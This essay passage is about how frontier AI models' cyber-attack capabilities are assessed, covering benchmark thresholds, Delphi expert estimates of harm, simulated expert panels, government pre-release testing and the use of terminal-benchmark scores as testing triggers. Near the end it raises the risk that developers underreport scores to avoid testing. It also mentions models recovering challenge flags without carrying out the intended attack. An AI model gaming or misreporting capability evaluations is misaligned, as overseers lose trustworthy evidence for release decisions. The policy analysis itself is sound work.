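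The tests still leave some uncertainty, because a model that could take over a quarter of all such machines would fail on all ten in a random sample about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). Meta acknowledges two other limits. It gave the agents only basic tools, and it didn't retrain the model for attacks, as a skilled user of an open-weight model could.

The comparison with rivals shows only that one more release adds little risk, while the threshold is used to judge whether the risk is low. If every developer compares its model with the strongest one already available, a company could use a rival's dangerous model to justify releasing its own.

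### From a score to a probability of harm

Thresholds divide models into a few risk levels. Some researchers have instead asked experts to estimate the probability of harm from a model with a given score. They often use the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons, and then revise their estimates.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Murray and colleagues. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the experts imagined an attacker with a language model that could solve that task but nothing harder, and estimated the attacker's chance of successfully developing malware. The researchers told them to assume a 25% chance without a model. The experts' estimates link the hardest task a model can solve to the attacker's probability of success.

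Suppose the experts estimated a 40% chance of success for attackers using a model. If 1,000 attackers tried each year, the model would raise the number of successes from 250, at the 25% baseline, to 400. If each success caused $1 million in damage, the extra harm would be $150 million. If the experts had estimated 30% instead, the extra harm would be $50 million. All of these figures except the 25% baseline are invented.

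The weakest step in estimating risk from benchmark results is the inference from solving a puzzle to developing malware successfully. Nobody has measured that relationship, and a modest disagreement about it changes the risk estimate threefold. The benchmark score can also be misleading, because a model can recover the flag of a very hard challenge without carrying out the intended attack. Finally, every model that solves all of Cybench gets the same estimate, however far its ability exceeds what the benchmark tests.

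Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could replace the experts. They gave panels of five simulated experts the scores of several agents on a security benchmark and asked them to predict another agent's score. Predictions from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 or 6 points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the average score. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the agents' names, the predictions became little better than random.

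This suggests that a model's general reputation is a good guide to its security scores, at least when the agents range from weak to strong, but it doesn't show that the panels can predict harm. The simulated panels agreed with human experts on most questions, but both groups could share the same mistaken assumptions. In a ransomware study, the two groups disagreed systematically until Lorenz and Fritz clarified an ambiguous question. If wording alone can change an estimate that much, a precise-looking probability may be less reliable than it looks.

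### Government testing and legal duties

Governments test models partly because a developer has an interest in its own ratings. AISI is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that often tests models before release. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, a few days before launch. AISI first published the results two weeks after the release, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

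Its American counterpart, CAISI, also tests models, and the two examined Kimi K3 together before Moonshot AI released the weights. Government tests are especially useful for open-weight models, because a release can't be reversed and the developer may not publish a rating.

The United States also planned a more formal system. Axios reported in the summer that federal agencies had until 1 August to establish a classified process for benchmarking frontier models, and that AI companies objected to the existing, largely ad hoc tests. Developers' published ratings don't make the outcome clear. OpenAI's account of Astra's cyber capabilities, published a month after the deadline, cites no result from such a process.

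Keeping tests secret prevents developers from training on them and models from memorizing the answers. But outsiders can't check whether the tests are fair or whether the results justify a decision. That would matter a great deal if the government used them to restrict access to a model, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. An accompanying voluntary code of practice lists offensive cyber capability among the risks to assess. Neither the Act nor the code defines a dangerous model by its score on a terminal-use benchmark.

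### A terminal score as an early trigger

A regulator or developer could use a terminal score to decide which models need full cyber testing. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar approach, which uses training compute as an initial signal and then compares the model with an earlier one to see whether general capability has changed materially. A terminal benchmark could be used for that comparison because it tests the long, practical work that an attack also requires.

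Terminal-use scores are often available at no extra cost because developers and independent testers already publish them. Refusals also affect these scores less than they affect scores on security tests. Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench because of refusals, but its terminal score immediately showed that it was among the strongest models. Developers could also run a terminal benchmark repeatedly during training and notice a jump in the score before the model was finished.

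It is hard to decide where to set the trigger. A trigger of 37.3%, Sol's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, would have picked out both Astra models, Claude Opus 5.5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro. It would have missed GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored only 21.5% but earned more than half the credit on ExploitBench. A lower trigger would catch more such models but also lead to more unnecessary tests. Testers would also need to reset the trigger for each version of the benchmark, since repairs alone have raised a model's score by 12 points.

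A developer could also train a small model specifically for hacking without much improving its score on terminal-use benchmarks. If a high score led to expensive tests or a delayed release, developers would have a reason to publish lower scores or none at all.

The most serious objection to using terminal scores is that a cheap security test would usually be better. A full run of Terminal-Bench 4.0 can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, while each pass through Dhakal and colleagues' web-hacking challenges with GPT-5 cost less than $28. Developers with access to a model before release can run both kinds of test and have little reason to rely on the terminal score alone. The score is most useful to outsiders who can't get past a model's refusals, or who have to choose which of many new models to examine first. They could reasonably test a model sooner because of a high score, but they shouldn't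 skip testing it because of a low one.
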